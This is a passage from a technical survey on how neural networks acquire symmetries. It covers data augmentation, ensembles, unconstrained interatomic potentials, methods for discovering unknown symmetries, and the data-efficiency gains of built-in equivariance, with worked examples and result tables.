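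The penalty reduced accuracy from 94.0% to 87.9% for quarter-turns, and from 96.2% to 93.1% in a similar experiment with shifts. They attribute this to the network becoming invariant to rotation partly by responding less to every change in its input. Their measurements support this explanation better than their proof does. The proof concerns a linear network h(x) = Wx trained on the penalty alone, with one input and one transformation. Training then removes the network's response to the difference x − gx and leaves its response to perpendicular changes unchanged. This is the intended effect and gives no reason to expect a loss of accuracy. They chose ν large enough to raise the pixel similarity to at least 0.95, and a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less.

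### Ensembles of augmented networks

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Jan Gerken and Pan Kessel proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) that an infinite ensemble of very wide networks, trained with full augmentation, is exactly equivariant throughout training and at every input, including those far from the data. Oskar Nordenfors and Axel Flinth extended the result to networks of ordinary width, under a condition on the architecture, in *Ensembles Provably Learn Equivariance through Data Augmentation* (2024).

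In the toy model, c and d kept their random starting values. If the designer draws both from the same distribution with mean zero, their averages over many trained models are zero. The ensemble then predicts 3 for both inputs, 3 and −3, regardless of the correct outputs, although almost none of its members are symmetric at those points.

The same reasoning works for a network whose first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W. Its output at gx equals the output at x of an otherwise identical partner network with the first-layer matrix Wg. Suppose g is a rotation or a reordering, and the entries of W are drawn independently from one normal distribution with mean zero. The partner's starting weights are then as likely as the original's. The two networks also have the same augmented loss, so gradient descent changes them in matching ways and they remain partners after training. Each trained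 network is therefore as likely as its partner, so the average output over all trained networks is the same at x and gx, for every x.

The argument requires augmentation over the whole group, because otherwise the partners have different losses. The architecture must also allow each partner network. A convolutional network fails this condition under quarter-turns if, for example, all its filters cover an L-shaped patch of pixels. Real ensembles are also finite, so some asymmetry remains. With N independent members, it shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so eight networks reduce it by a factor of about 2.8 but take eight times the computation. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) uses this rate as a guide when measuring the equivariance error of ensembles of up to eight networks.

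### Averaging at test time

For a finite group, group averaging makes the predictions of even a single trained network exactly symmetric. Averaging after training made the toy function f₃ less accurate, but augmentation removes this problem on the training orbits because the network has also learned the transformed copies of the training data.

With a convex loss, averaging cannot increase the mean loss over an orbit. Lyle and colleagues use this fact to show that averaging is at least as good as augmentation alone when the data distribution is symmetric. For squared error and an invariant target, the gain is

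average of (h(gx) − y)² = (h̄(x) − y)² + variance of h(gx) over the orbit,

where h̄ is the averaged model. Suppose the correct output is 5 and a network returns 4.8, 5.2, 5.1 and 5.3 for the four quarter-turns of an image. Its mean squared error is 0.045. The average output is 5.1, with a squared error of 0.01, and the variance accounts for the other 0.035. Averaging removes only the variance, so it helps little if the network makes the same mistake in every orientation.

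For continuous rotations, a finite grid of orientations usually leaves a small error.

### Transformers beyond the trained range

The early tests changed the kind of image. Santos-Escriche and colleagues instead kept the same kind of object and made the transformations larger. They trained a small transformer, with two blocks and about 51,000 weights, to sort three-dimensional shapes into ten categories. Each shape was a cloud of 1,024 points with coordinates between −1 and 1. The test transformations were all outside the range used for augmentation:

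| Transformation | Training range | Test range |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
| Shift | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Enlargement | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

Success in training does not guarantee success in this test. A network that was invariant to quarter-turns at every input would also be invariant to half-turns, because two quarter-turns make a half-turn. But in the augmented data, upright shapes are paired only with shapes turned by less than 90 degrees, so a shape turned by 90 degrees is never paired with one turned by 180.

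The transformer nevertheless stayed largely invariant beyond the training range. Enlargement was the easiest transformation and shifting the hardest. A Deep Sets network with about the same number of weights did much worse, and its accuracy on the larger shifts was close to guessing. PointNet, which has modules for aligning its input, was slightly more accurate than the transformer on rotations but less invariant to shifts. The study found similar results when transformers predicted a property of small molecules, although invariance to large shifts depended more on the number of augmented copies.

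Attention patterns in the trained networks help to explain this. A rotation can change a point's attention scores without changing its attention weights, as long as it adds the same number to all of that point's scores. In the trained transformer, the attention weights hardly changed when the shape was rotated.

For shifts, every point in the first block attended mostly to a single landmark point, often the same one in every shifted copy. The block adds the result of attention to each point's own features, and the two tended to have opposite signs. This is roughly a subtraction, which cancels a shift t:

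(x_i + t) − (x_landmark + t) = x_i − x_landmark.

When the experimenters removed the step that adds the two together, the network could no longer be both accurate and invariant. The cancellation works for a shift of any size, as long as the network still selects the same landmark.

The network relied on layer normalisation to handle enlargement. This standard step subtracts the mean from a point's features and divides them by their spread, so doubling all the features leaves the result almost unchanged.

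Transformations that change angles, such as stretching and shearing, were much harder to learn. The experiments tested these on shapes that differ in topology, such as a sphere, a ring and two linked rings, because stretching doesn't change their labels. Even with many augmented copies, the transformer was less accurate and less invariant than for rotations, shifts or enlargements. Combining rotations with shifts also made learning harder on the ten-category task. One likely reason is that the combination has six parameters instead of three, so the same number of copies samples the possible transformations more sparsely.

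### Counting the copies for a potential

Most machine-learned potentials for simulating matter have built-in symmetry under shifts and reorderings of atoms, but several recent ones learn rotational symmetry from data. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) explain this choice by estimating how many transformed copies of a structure would be needed for augmentation. They assume that the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (a hundredth of a billionth of a metre), so the copies must be about that close together.

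| Symmetry | Estimated copies per structure |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shift, in a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³² |

The figure for rotations is the number of 0.1-ångström squares on a sphere with a radius of 4 ångströms, so it covers only the positions one distant atom can reach. Counting all three angles of a rotation would give about five million. The more important difference from shifts is that rotations are bounded. Outside a repeating cell, no finite set of copies covers all shifts, and Bigi and colleagues expect a potential that learned shifts from data to fail at coordinates beyond its training range. Large datasets also already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so a network needs fewer rotated copies.

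### How the symmetry forms during training

In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in PET, a transformer-based potential without built-in rotational symmetry. They split each output into parts that behave under rotation like a number, a vector or a feature of higher degree. Before training and for about the first 20 passes through the data, the outputs behaved almost entirely like plain numbers, even those meant to be forces. The vector part of the forces then suddenly became dominant, while the degree-2 part of the stress appeared only after about 200 passes.

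After training, the equivariance error was smaller than the prediction error. The median ratio of equivariance error to prediction error was 10% for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stresses. The network predicted forces and stresses directly. Because variance adds to squared error, removing an equivariance error that is 31% of the prediction error would reduce the prediction error by only about 5%.

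PET had trouble learning outputs unlike those it produced at the start of training. When it was trained to predict a quantity that changes sign under reflection, for slightly distorted copies of a single small molecule, it made no progress for about 120 passes through the training data and then improved rapidly. It failed completely to learn the degree-8 part of a molecule's electron density, and still predicted values near zero after 2,000 passes. Its equivariance error fell meanwhile, because an output of zero is perfectly equivariant. The network learned the task once its inputs included spherical harmonics up to degree 4 or 8. Networks with built-in symmetry can have a similar limitation. Abbott and colleagues found that when such a network kept only low-degree features, it could not fit some higher-degree outputs at all.

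Domina and colleagues also used a symmetry loss to retrain only the last linear layer of the finished network. The best weights for that layer have an exact formula, so retraining takes a single pass over the data, with each structure in many orientations. Retraining halved the equivariance error of the stress while increasing the prediction error by less than 1%. For most other outputs the improvement was modest, which suggests that ordinary augmentation had already removed most of the asymmetry that retraining the last layer could remove.

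### A test of 64 potentials

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* compares the rotational symmetry of 64 pretrained potentials. The test turns a cluster of 13 atoms into eight random orientations and measures two average residuals: the change in the energy, d_E, and the failure of the forces to rotate with the cluster, d_F. The score is

exp(−(d_E / 1 meV + d_F / 1 meV per ångström)),

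averaged over clusters of ten different elements. A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, a small unit of energy. The exponential makes the score very sensitive to small residuals:

| Sum of the two residuals, in these units | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.0003 |

The main families with built-in rotational symmetry, such as MACE and NequIP, scored above 0.98, while the unconstrained families PET, ORB and AllScAIP scored near 0. The unconstrained potentials are therefore measurably asymmetric, but the scores don't show by how much, since residuals of 8 and 800 meV per ångström both appear as 0.000. The most accurate of three specially adapted potentials in the same paper had a force error of 55 meV per ångström, about seven times the smaller residual. Unfamiliar inputs may also have contributed to the low scores, since one of the PET models was trained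 on databases of materials and the test used small isolated clusters.

The score did not depend on architecture alone. Two versions of EquiformerV2, an equivariant architecture, scored 0.05 and 0.02, which corresponds to residuals of about 3 to 4. ORB-v3, which Santos-Escriche and colleagues list among the models trained with a symmetry loss, scored 0.000 in every version. Rounding errors also lower the scores of potentials that use lower-precision arithmetic.

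In a separate test of mirror symmetry, DPA-4-Pro scored 0.04, which corresponds to an error of roughly 0.3% of the stress, compared with 0.99 for rotations. The inversion group has only two elements, so averaging the stresses of a structure and its inverted copy restores the symmetry to machine precision but doubles the computation.

### Unconstrained potentials in simulations

Bigi and colleagues tested whether the remaining asymmetry matters in practice. Their largest version of PET had 730 million weights and was about as good as the best equivariant potentials at identifying stable materials (an F1 score of 0.924, against 0.925 for the leader). Averaging its predictions over a grid of rotations significantly changed only the accuracy of optimised atomic positions. Abbott and colleagues likewise report that approximate symmetry had little effect on most of the measurable properties they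 predicted, such as infrared spectra.

In a simulation of moving atoms, a small error that always points the same way could build up over millions of steps. One remedy is to rotate the whole system at random before each evaluation and rotate the forces back afterwards. The errors then vary in direction and tend to cancel. Unlike averaging over a grid, this needs only one run of the network per step.

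Asymmetry in a potential can change the result when a program searches for the lowest-energy arrangement of a crystal. Titanium has a cubic structure that is stable at high temperature but not in a calculation without thermal motion. By the stabilizer argument, an equivariant potential must predict equal stress in all directions and zero forces for the perfect cubic crystal. The search therefore never leaves the cubic shape, even though other shapes have lower energy. PET predicted a slightly uneven stress, and the crystal deformed into a more stable structure. Averaging PET's predictions over rotations and inversions delayed the deformation but did not prevent it. Researchers can keep the cubic structure by removing the part of the forces and stresses that breaks its symmetry.

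Most deformations are much smaller, but they can make software misidentify a crystal's symmetry. Bigi and colleagues optimised 256,963 crystal structures with two versions of PET and checked whether each kept its original symmetry. When the software tolerated deviations of 0.01 ångström, 70% of structures kept their symmetry with the version that computed forces from the energy, but only 16% did with the version that predicted forces directly. With a tolerance of 0.1 ångström, the shares rose to 88% and 81%. Averaging over rotations and inversions raised the direct version's share from 16% to 77% at the 0.01 ångström tolerance.

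## Discovering an unknown symmetry from data

Data augmentation requires knowing which transformations preserve the correct answer. Sometimes nobody knows, though the data may show it. Suppose a collection of photographs shows most kinds of object from every side but a few kinds from only one side. A person would probably notice that turning an object doesn't change what it is, and would apply this to the few kinds as well. A network without the built-in symmetry would have to learn the rule from some objects and transfer it to others.

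### One missing pose

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this with handwritten digits. They rotated every digit to eight evenly spaced angles and trained networks on nine of the ten classes at all eight angles. They left the upright pose of the remaining class, for example the 5s, out of training and used it as the test. They repeated the experiment with each class in turn.

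A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did nearly as well on ordinary held-out images as on the training images, but far worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. With enough angles in the training data, the networks succeeded on the missing pose. But their accuracy rose gradually as the number of angles increased, without the sudden jump one might expect if a network had discovered the general rule.

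### Similarity between images

Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of very wide networks. Training a network becomes equivalent to kernel regression as its layers become infinitely wide. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training input. The function that measures similarity, called the kernel, depends on the architecture and stays fixed during training.

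Consider a small case with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each class contains one image and its half-turned copy, so there are two orbits of two points. Suppose the four points alternate around a ring: +1, −1, +1, −1. Let a be the similarity between neighbours, which belong to different classes, and b the similarity between the two images of one class. Each image has similarity 1 to itself. The table of similarities is then

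(1, a, b, a)
(a, 1, a, b)
(b, a, 1, a)
(a, b, a, 1).

Each row is the previous row moved one place to the right, as in the weight matrix of a convolution on a ring. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. Multiplying it by certain repeating patterns only rescales them, and Fourier analysis supplies these patterns for a circulant table of any size. Here they are

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with the factor 1 + 2a + b
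- (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with the factor 1 − b
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with the factor 1 − 2a + b.

The last pattern alternates in the same way as the labels. Now remove one point labelled +1 and predict its label from the other three. Perin and Deny prove that the error is

error = (1/λ_alt) / (average of 1/λ over all patterns),

where λ stands for the factors and λ_alt is the factor of the alternating pattern. The prediction is 1 minus this error, so it has the wrong sign if the error exceeds 1.

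If images of different classes are more alike than the two images of one class, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the error is 2.51 and the prediction is −1.51. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the error is 0.57 and the prediction is 0.43, which has the correct sign. The data are equally symmetric in both cases, and only the similarities differ.

The same holds for larger orbits. Moving the classes further apart raises λ_alt and lowers the error. Adding more angles makes neighbouring images on an orbit more alike, which adds patterns with very small factors and so raises the average in the denominator. A network can therefore fill in a missing pose when the nearest training images are slightly rotated copies from the same class. Seeing other digits upright does not help nearly as much.

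The formula includes built-in invariance as a special case. An invariant network treats an image and its half-turned copy as identical, so b = 1. Then 1 − b is zero, its inverse is infinite and the error is zero. Perin and Deny found zero error on shifted digits, to numerical precision, in a convolutional network that averaged its final responses over all positions. A convolutional network with an ordinary fully connected last layer did not generalise well, because that layer is not invariant.

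Real digits do not alternate evenly around a ring, so Perin and Deny had to average the similarities to make the table circulant. The approximation still predicted fairly well which pairs of digits would cause errors, and how accuracy rises with the number of angles in a trained network of ordinary width. The theory assumes a fixed similarity function, but training can change which inputs a network treats as similar, and Perin and Deny do not rule out that some networks learn symmetries this way. The transformers that stayed largely invariant beyond their augmentation range are a partial counterexample to the pessimistic reading, although their training data included transformed copies of shapes from every class.

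### Invariance in rare classes

In a related experiment, every class had some transformed examples, but some classes had very few. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, used Kuzushiji-49, which contains 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters. The largest class in their training sets had 4,828 images and the smallest had five. In one version they rotated each image by a random angle, and in others they changed the background brightness or stroke thickness.

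They then transformed test images and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The networks were much less invariant for the small classes than for the large ones under all three kinds of transformation. Showing the rare classes more often during training reduced the problem but did not remove it, since repeating five images adds no new rotations. The trend remained when every class had the same number of original images and the larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies. The variety of transformations within a class therefore seems to matter more than the number of different characters.

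Zhou and colleagues improved the transfer by training a separate generative network to imitate the variation in the data. This network did not receive class labels, which encouraged it to learn changes that apply to any character. Adding its outputs to the training examples made classifiers more invariant on the small classes. They tried this for brightness and stroke thickness but not for rotation, because they knew of no similar generative network that had learned to rotate images.

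### Learning a range of transformations

Other methods search for the symmetry explicitly. The ordinary training loss is a poor guide for this search, because imposing a symmetry only restricts the functions a network can compute and so cannot improve the best possible fit to the training data.

Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, add an explicit preference for symmetry. Their method, Augerino, starts from six kinds of image transformation: horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, horizontal and vertical scaling, and shearing. It learns a range θ for each kind while it trains the network on randomly transformed images. Training minimises

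prediction loss on transformed images − λ‖θ‖²,

so wider ranges are better unless they increase the prediction loss. If rotating images by up to 45 degrees leaves their labels correct, the prediction loss is nearly flat up to that angle, and even a small λ is enough to widen the range. Beyond it, the prediction loss rises steeply and stops the expansion.

In one test of Augerino, each image showed one of two video-game characters, rotated to within 45 degrees of upright or of upside down, and the label gave the character and which way up it was. Augerino learned a range of rotations of about 45 degrees in each direction. It learned the full range of rotations for randomly rotated digits, and found no invariance when the task was to predict the angle of a rotated face.

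In all of these tests, the data could stop the range from expanding. Suppose instead that a dataset contains upright 6s but no 9s. A flexible network can learn to label a 6 correctly at any angle, so the prediction loss doesn't penalize a wider range of rotations, and the extra term pushes the range towards a full circle. Augerino would then extrapolate its label for upright 6s to upside-down ones because its designers built in a preference for wider ranges.

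### Scoring symmetries by marginal likelihood

Bayesian statistics offers a way to compare symmetries without adding such a preference by hand. The marginal likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the training labels before training, averaged over all settings of its weights:

p(labels | symmetry) = ∫ p(labels | weights, symmetry) p(weights) d(weights).

The four-bit strings show why this can favour a symmetry. An unrestricted model assigns equal probability to all 65,536 functions, and an order-blind model assigns equal probability to its 32. If the training data label 0001, 0010 and 0100 as 0, the unrestricted model gives these labels a probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8. The order-blind model gives them 1/2, because the three strings lie on one orbit and must have the same label. The data therefore favour order-blindness by a factor of four. If one of the three labels had been 1,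 the data would have had zero probability under the order-blind model.

However, if the labelled strings are 0000, 0001 and 0011, no two of them share an orbit, so both models give any set of labels a probability of 1/8. The marginal likelihood then provides no evidence for or against the symmetry.

For a real network, nobody can compute the integral exactly. Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, approximate it from the trained weights and the curvature of the loss around them:

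log p(labels | symmetry) ≈ log p(labels, trained weights | symmetry) − ½ log|H/2π|.

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the negative log of the joint probability. If small changes to the weights would spoil the fit, these derivatives are large and the score is lower. The method adjusts the same six ranges as Augerino to increase the score.

For digits with known rotations, shifts or changes of scale, the method learned approximately the right ranges for the transformations present and kept the ranges for the others near zero. On a set of small photographs in random orientations, it reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for Augerino and 54.2% for a network without learned invariance. The test images had the same transformations as the training images, so these results don't show how the method extrapolates.

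### Learning the transformations themselves

Augerino starts from transformations that its designers specified. Two later methods learn the transformations too, as generators. A generator is a matrix L that describes an infinitesimal transformation, and the matrix exponential exp(tL) gives the transformation of size t. For example, the generator of rotations in the plane has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Its exponential exp(tL) rotates the plane by the angle t, so a method that finds this one matrix has found the whole group of rotations.

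Yang, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery*, learn generators with a method called LieGAN. It transforms training examples and their labels, while a discriminator network learns to tell the transformed examples from the originals. Training adjusts the generators to make this harder. An added term penalises transformations that leave the data almost unchanged, since no discriminator could detect a transformation that does nothing.

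In one test, Yang and colleagues applied LieGAN to simulations of two equal masses circling each other, where the task was to predict their next positions. LieGAN found the generator of rotations almost exactly. On test data with a different distribution from the training data, an ordinary network had a mean squared error of 0.085. Augmenting the training data with the discovered symmetry reduced the error to 0.000038, close to the 0.000014 achieved with true rotations.

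But LieGAN looks for a symmetry of the data distribution rather than of the true function. For rotations, its main theorem about recovering the full symmetry requires the data to be spread evenly along each orbit. If every mug in a dataset stands upright, the discriminator can easily recognise an upside-down mug as artificial, so training tends to steer LieGAN away from half-turns. For uneven data, Yang and colleagues also prove the weaker guarantee that a partly correct set of generators scores better than an entirely wrong one.

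*LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) uses the task's labels instead of a discriminator. It trains the generators together with the prediction network and penalises the difference between the prediction at gx and the transformed label gy. A transformation that makes the labels inconsistent increases this penalty. In the experiment, the training digits were rotated by up to 90 degrees in either direction, and the test digits by angles in the other half of the circle. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

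| Method | Trained and tested on all angles | Trained on half, tested on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 96.2 | 55.2 |
| Augerino, extended to all linear transformations | 96.9 | 57.7 |
| Augmentation with LieGAN's symmetry | 98.7 | 91.6 |
| LieAugmenter | 99.1 | 90.8 |
| Augmentation with true rotations | 99.1 | 99.1 |

LieAugmenter and LieGAN both extrapolated well, and the difference between them was small compared with LieAugmenter's standard deviation of 6.5 points between runs. On a version of the two-body task where the training data placed the first body in only two of the four quadrants, LieAugmenter did about as well as augmentation with true rotations, while the other two discovery methods had much larger errors.

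In the same experiment, a network described as having built-in quarter-turn invariance scored only 55.6% on the unseen angles. Each unseen angle is a quarter-turn away from a training angle, so an exactly invariant network would have kept nearly all its accuracy. Some part of the tested network must have broken the symmetry.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method finds only true symmetries. One condition is that small candidate transformations never move an input outside the space on which the data determine the function. Since small transformations can be repeated, this space must contain the whole orbit of every input in it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiment with half of the circle missing, although the method succeeded there.

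The method also returned a generator when trained on data from a random function with no continuous symmetry, but that generator had a single large entry, in a different place in each run. Repeating the search is therefore a useful check, although a generator found in every run could still be wrong for inputs outside the data.

### Repeating a learned step

Another approach learns how a transformation changes an image's internal representation, rather than the image itself. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) train a matrix φ together with an encoder that turns each image into a list of 70 numbers. Rotating the image by 36 degrees should multiply its list by φ, so rotating it by k such steps should multiply the list by φᵏ. If φ is accurate for one step, applying it four times gives the effect of a 144-degree rotation, even though that rotation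 never occurred in training.

The training data contained digits on noisy backgrounds, rotated by at most 72 degrees either way. At test time, the method tries every possible rotation, undoes it by applying φ in reverse, and keeps the result most similar to a stored set of reference lists. On unseen angles, it reached about 86% to 87% accuracy, compared with 25% to 32% for a similar network without φ. Accuracy rose above 95% when the experimenters supplied the true angle, so most of the errors came from guessing the angle wrong.

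Repetition can also multiply small errors. Training covered horizontal shifts of up to four pixels in either direction. Accuracy was between 92% and 94% in that range but fell to 72% at the largest shift, 14 pixels. Dinh and Deny point out that there is no theory yet for how far beyond the training range such a matrix stays accurate. Their method also requires data on how far each training image has been rotated or shifted, which is a lot of information about a symmetry that is supposed to be unknown.

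### What the search takes for granted

Each method can find a symmetry only within the family of transformations it searches. Augerino searches six kinds of image distortion. LieGAN and LieAugmenter search linear transformations of chosen coordinates, and their standard forms include only those that can be built up continuously from no change. This excludes reflections, for example, so neither could discover that a molecule and its mirror image have the same energy. In the two-body task, the designers also specified that the transformation act on each body's position and momentum separately.

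The methods also assume that a symmetry seen on some inputs holds on the rest, but this can be false. Most capital letters remain recognisable after a quarter-turn, but an N becomes a Z. If a dataset contains many other letters at every angle, only upright Ns, and no Zs, a method could correctly discover rotation invariance for the other letters and then classify every Z as an N.

### Two symmetries that fit the same data

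Even a correct observation about every training example may not identify the group. The letters A, T, U and Y look the same in a mirror that swaps left and right. For these letters, a half-turn and a top-to-bottom flip produce exactly the same picture. Suppose the training data contain all four letters both upright and upside down, together with the lower-case letters b and d in their upright positions only. (Assume a plain typeface, in which b, d, p and q are the same shape in four positions.)

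Invariance under half-turns fits these data perfectly, and so does invariance under top-to-bottom flips. But they disagree about the letters p and q:

| Assumed symmetry | Label for p | Label for q |
|---|---|---|
| Half-turn | d | b |
| Top-to-bottom flip | b | d |

Both groups have two elements and sort the training images into the same orbits, so they have the same marginal likelihood if all functions with the assumed symmetry are equally likely beforehand. For a neural network, the prior over weights might favour one group, but that preference would not come from the data. Held-out images from the same source contain no p or q, so they can't show which group is right, just as they can't reveal a wrong symmetry. The designer can't avoid the choice by assuming both symmetries, because a half-turn followed by a top-to-bottom flip turns b into d, and the data give these different labels.

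Something similar happened with real digits. Mourdoukoutas, Federici and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Invariant Deep Neural Networks*, built a network that learns a probability for each of three options: invariance under quarter-turns, invariance under flips, and no invariance. When they trained it on upright digits, the network gave quarter-turns and flips almost equal probability.

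Compared with an ordinary fully connected network, the resulting compromise raised accuracy from 43.3% to 58.2% on rotated digits and from 64.1% to 72.3% on flipped ones, but lowered it from 98.3% to 94.2% on upright digits. The gains probably came more from the list of options than from anything the network found in the data, since upright digits contain few rotated or flipped copies of one another. In the example with letters, a single labelled p would be enough to decide between the half-turn and the flip.

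## Data efficiency, scale and the cost of built-in symmetry

Engineers usually build a symmetry into a network so that it learns from fewer examples and is more accurate on inputs like those it trained on. Whether the symmetry achieves this is a separate question from whether it helps the network extrapolate, and the answers can differ. VN-PointNet, for example, classified objects equally well in every orientation, but was 8.4 points less accurate than the ordinary PointNet on objects in familiar orientations.

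### The gain in linear regression

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated the exact benefit of built-in symmetry for a very simple learner. The target output is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The true weights respect a symmetry, and the inputs are independent normal variables with equal variances, so an input vector is as likely as any of its transformed copies. An ordinary least-squares fit to n examples gives weights w. Averaging w over the symmetry group gives symmetric weights w̄ and leaves a remainder w − w̄.

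Because the inputs are distributed symmetrically, the outputs of the two parts are uncorrelated. Dropping the remainder therefore lowers the mean squared error by exactly the remainder's own mean square. If n is greater than d + 1, the expected reduction is

σ² × a / (n − d − 1),

where a is the number of free weights that the symmetry removes.

With 200 examples and 100 inputs whose order doesn't matter, a weighted sum that doesn't depend on the order must give every input the same weight, so one free weight remains and a = 99. The reduction is σ² × 99/99 = σ², so averaging removes an error as large as the noise. The reduction is smaller for a weaker symmetry. If the symmetry only requires the output to ignore the sign of the first input, then a = 1 and the reduction is σ²/99.

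Lawrence and colleagues give formulas for the errors themselves, not counting the noise that no model can predict. In the example with 100 inputs, they are

- 100/99 ≈ 1.01 σ² for the ordinary fit
- 1/99 ≈ 0.010 σ² if the designer averages the weights after fitting
- 1/198 ≈ 0.005 σ² if the model has a single shared weight from the start.

In this linear setting, augmenting the data with every transformed copy gives the same result as sharing the weight. With 10,100 examples instead of 200, the ordinary fit's error is only 0.01 σ², so sharing the weight removes little error in absolute terms. The shared-weight model's error is still about 100 times smaller, and whether that matters depends on how much accuracy the task needs.

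### Gains of up to the size of the group

The group of reorderings of 100 inputs has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ elements, but the gain in the example was only a factor of 200. A linear model has just 100 weights, so the symmetry has little to remove. Kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between inputs, can learn more complicated functions, so it can gain more.

Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, compared an ordinary kernel K with its average over a finite group of reorderings:

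K_G(x, x′) = average of K(gx, x′) over all g in the group.

With enough data, the averaged kernel learns as if it had |G| times as many examples, where |G| is the size of the group. Each label then counts as a label for every input in its orbit, as it did for the bit strings.

Built-in symmetry gives its full gain in data efficiency only with large samples, because a learner with few examples can fit only simple functions, and symmetry excludes a smaller share of those. Take polynomials in three variables that must stay the same when the variables are reordered. Of the three terms of degree 1 (x, y and z), only one combination, x + y + z, is symmetric, so a third of the dimensions remain. At degree 10, 14 of 66 dimensions remain (21%), and at degree 30, 91 of 496 (18%). The share approaches one sixth because three variables have six orderings. The saving therefore starts at a factor of about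 three and rises towards six as more data allow the learner to fit finer detail. For a very large symmetry group, reaching the full factor may take more data than anyone could collect.

*The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* extends the theory to continuous groups. The error shrinks in proportion to

(σ² × volume of the orbit space / n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where s measures how smooth the true function is and d is now the dimension of the orbit space. A finite group divides the volume by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying n by |G|. A continuous group lowers d and so changes the exponent. Suppose s = 6 and rotations reduce the dimension from 6 to 3, as they did for the water molecule. The exponent then rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so ten times as much data divides the error by 6.3 instead of 4.6.

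Bietti and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, so all points on an orbit are equally likely. The proof for continuous groups also assumes even sampling, although the paper states that its results hold for uneven sampling too. Adly's petal task met the assumption, but the measurements of the data saving were too noisy to confirm that it is proportional to the group's size.

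### Uneven data

If the data are uneven, symmetrising a model after training can make it much worse. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, so swapping the inputs makes no difference, but x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ only 0.01. An ordinary fit estimates the weight of x₂ poorly because x₂ hardly varies, but for the same reason the mistake has little effect on the output. Averaging the two weights transfers half of the mistake to x₁, which varies much more, so the output error grows. With 103 examples, Lawrence and colleagues' formula gives an error of 0.02 σ² before averaging and 0.26 σ² after it. A model with one shared weight from the start has an error of 0.01 σ².

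Lawrence and colleagues prove that when there are clearly more examples than weights, fitting a symmetric linear model beats the ordinary fit, however uneven the data are. But neural networks often have more weights than training examples, and then building in a true symmetry can hurt.

Augmenting a dataset with random rotations can increase a model's error even when the correct label doesn't depend on orientation. If every lamp in a dataset stands upright and every boat lies flat, an ordinary network can separate most lamps from boats by their height, which is easier than recognising a lamp in any position. Random rotation removes this clue. Lawrence and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with more weights than examples. They show that augmentation increases the error if symmetric and non-symmetric features are very strongly correlated and the correlations involve fewer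 directions than there are examples. The ordinary model can use both kinds of feature, while augmentation leaves only the symmetric ones.

### Testing a dataset for preferred orientations

Lawrence and colleagues also propose a simple test for distributional symmetry breaking. They randomly transform each example in half of the dataset, leave the other half alone, and train a small classifier to tell the two halves apart. They then measure its accuracy on new examples. If every orientation is equally likely, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy is 50%. If every example has the same orientation, accuracy approaches 100% for rotations in space. For quarter-turns, the highest possible accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the transformed examples are turned by 0 degrees and so don't change.

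The table shows the result for four standard tasks and how well several networks performed on the original test data. The last column gives the ordinary network's result on randomly rotated test data. ModelNet40 is the collection of objects from the earlier point-cloud tests. QM7b and QM9 are collections of small molecules, whose dipole moments the networks had to predict.

| Task | Test for preferred orientations (%) | Ordinary network | Trained with augmentation | Equivariant network | Ordinary network, rotated test |
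|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy (%) | 86.9 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 40.7 |
| ModelNet40, accuracy (%) | 93.9 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 60.1 | 16.9 |
| QM7b, error in dipole vector | 89.7 | 100 | 52 | 41 | 161 |
| QM9, error in dipole size | 98.3 | 275 | 245 | 131 | 471 |

All four datasets have strongly preferred orientations. Lawrence and colleagues suspect that those in QM9 come from the software that generated the molecular structures, which can align molecules by default. On ModelNet40, augmentation lowered accuracy by 16 points on the original test data, but the ordinary network did far worse on rotated objects. The better choice therefore depends on whether rotated objects will occur in use. On the molecules, however, augmentation and equivariance reduced the error even on the original, aligned test data.

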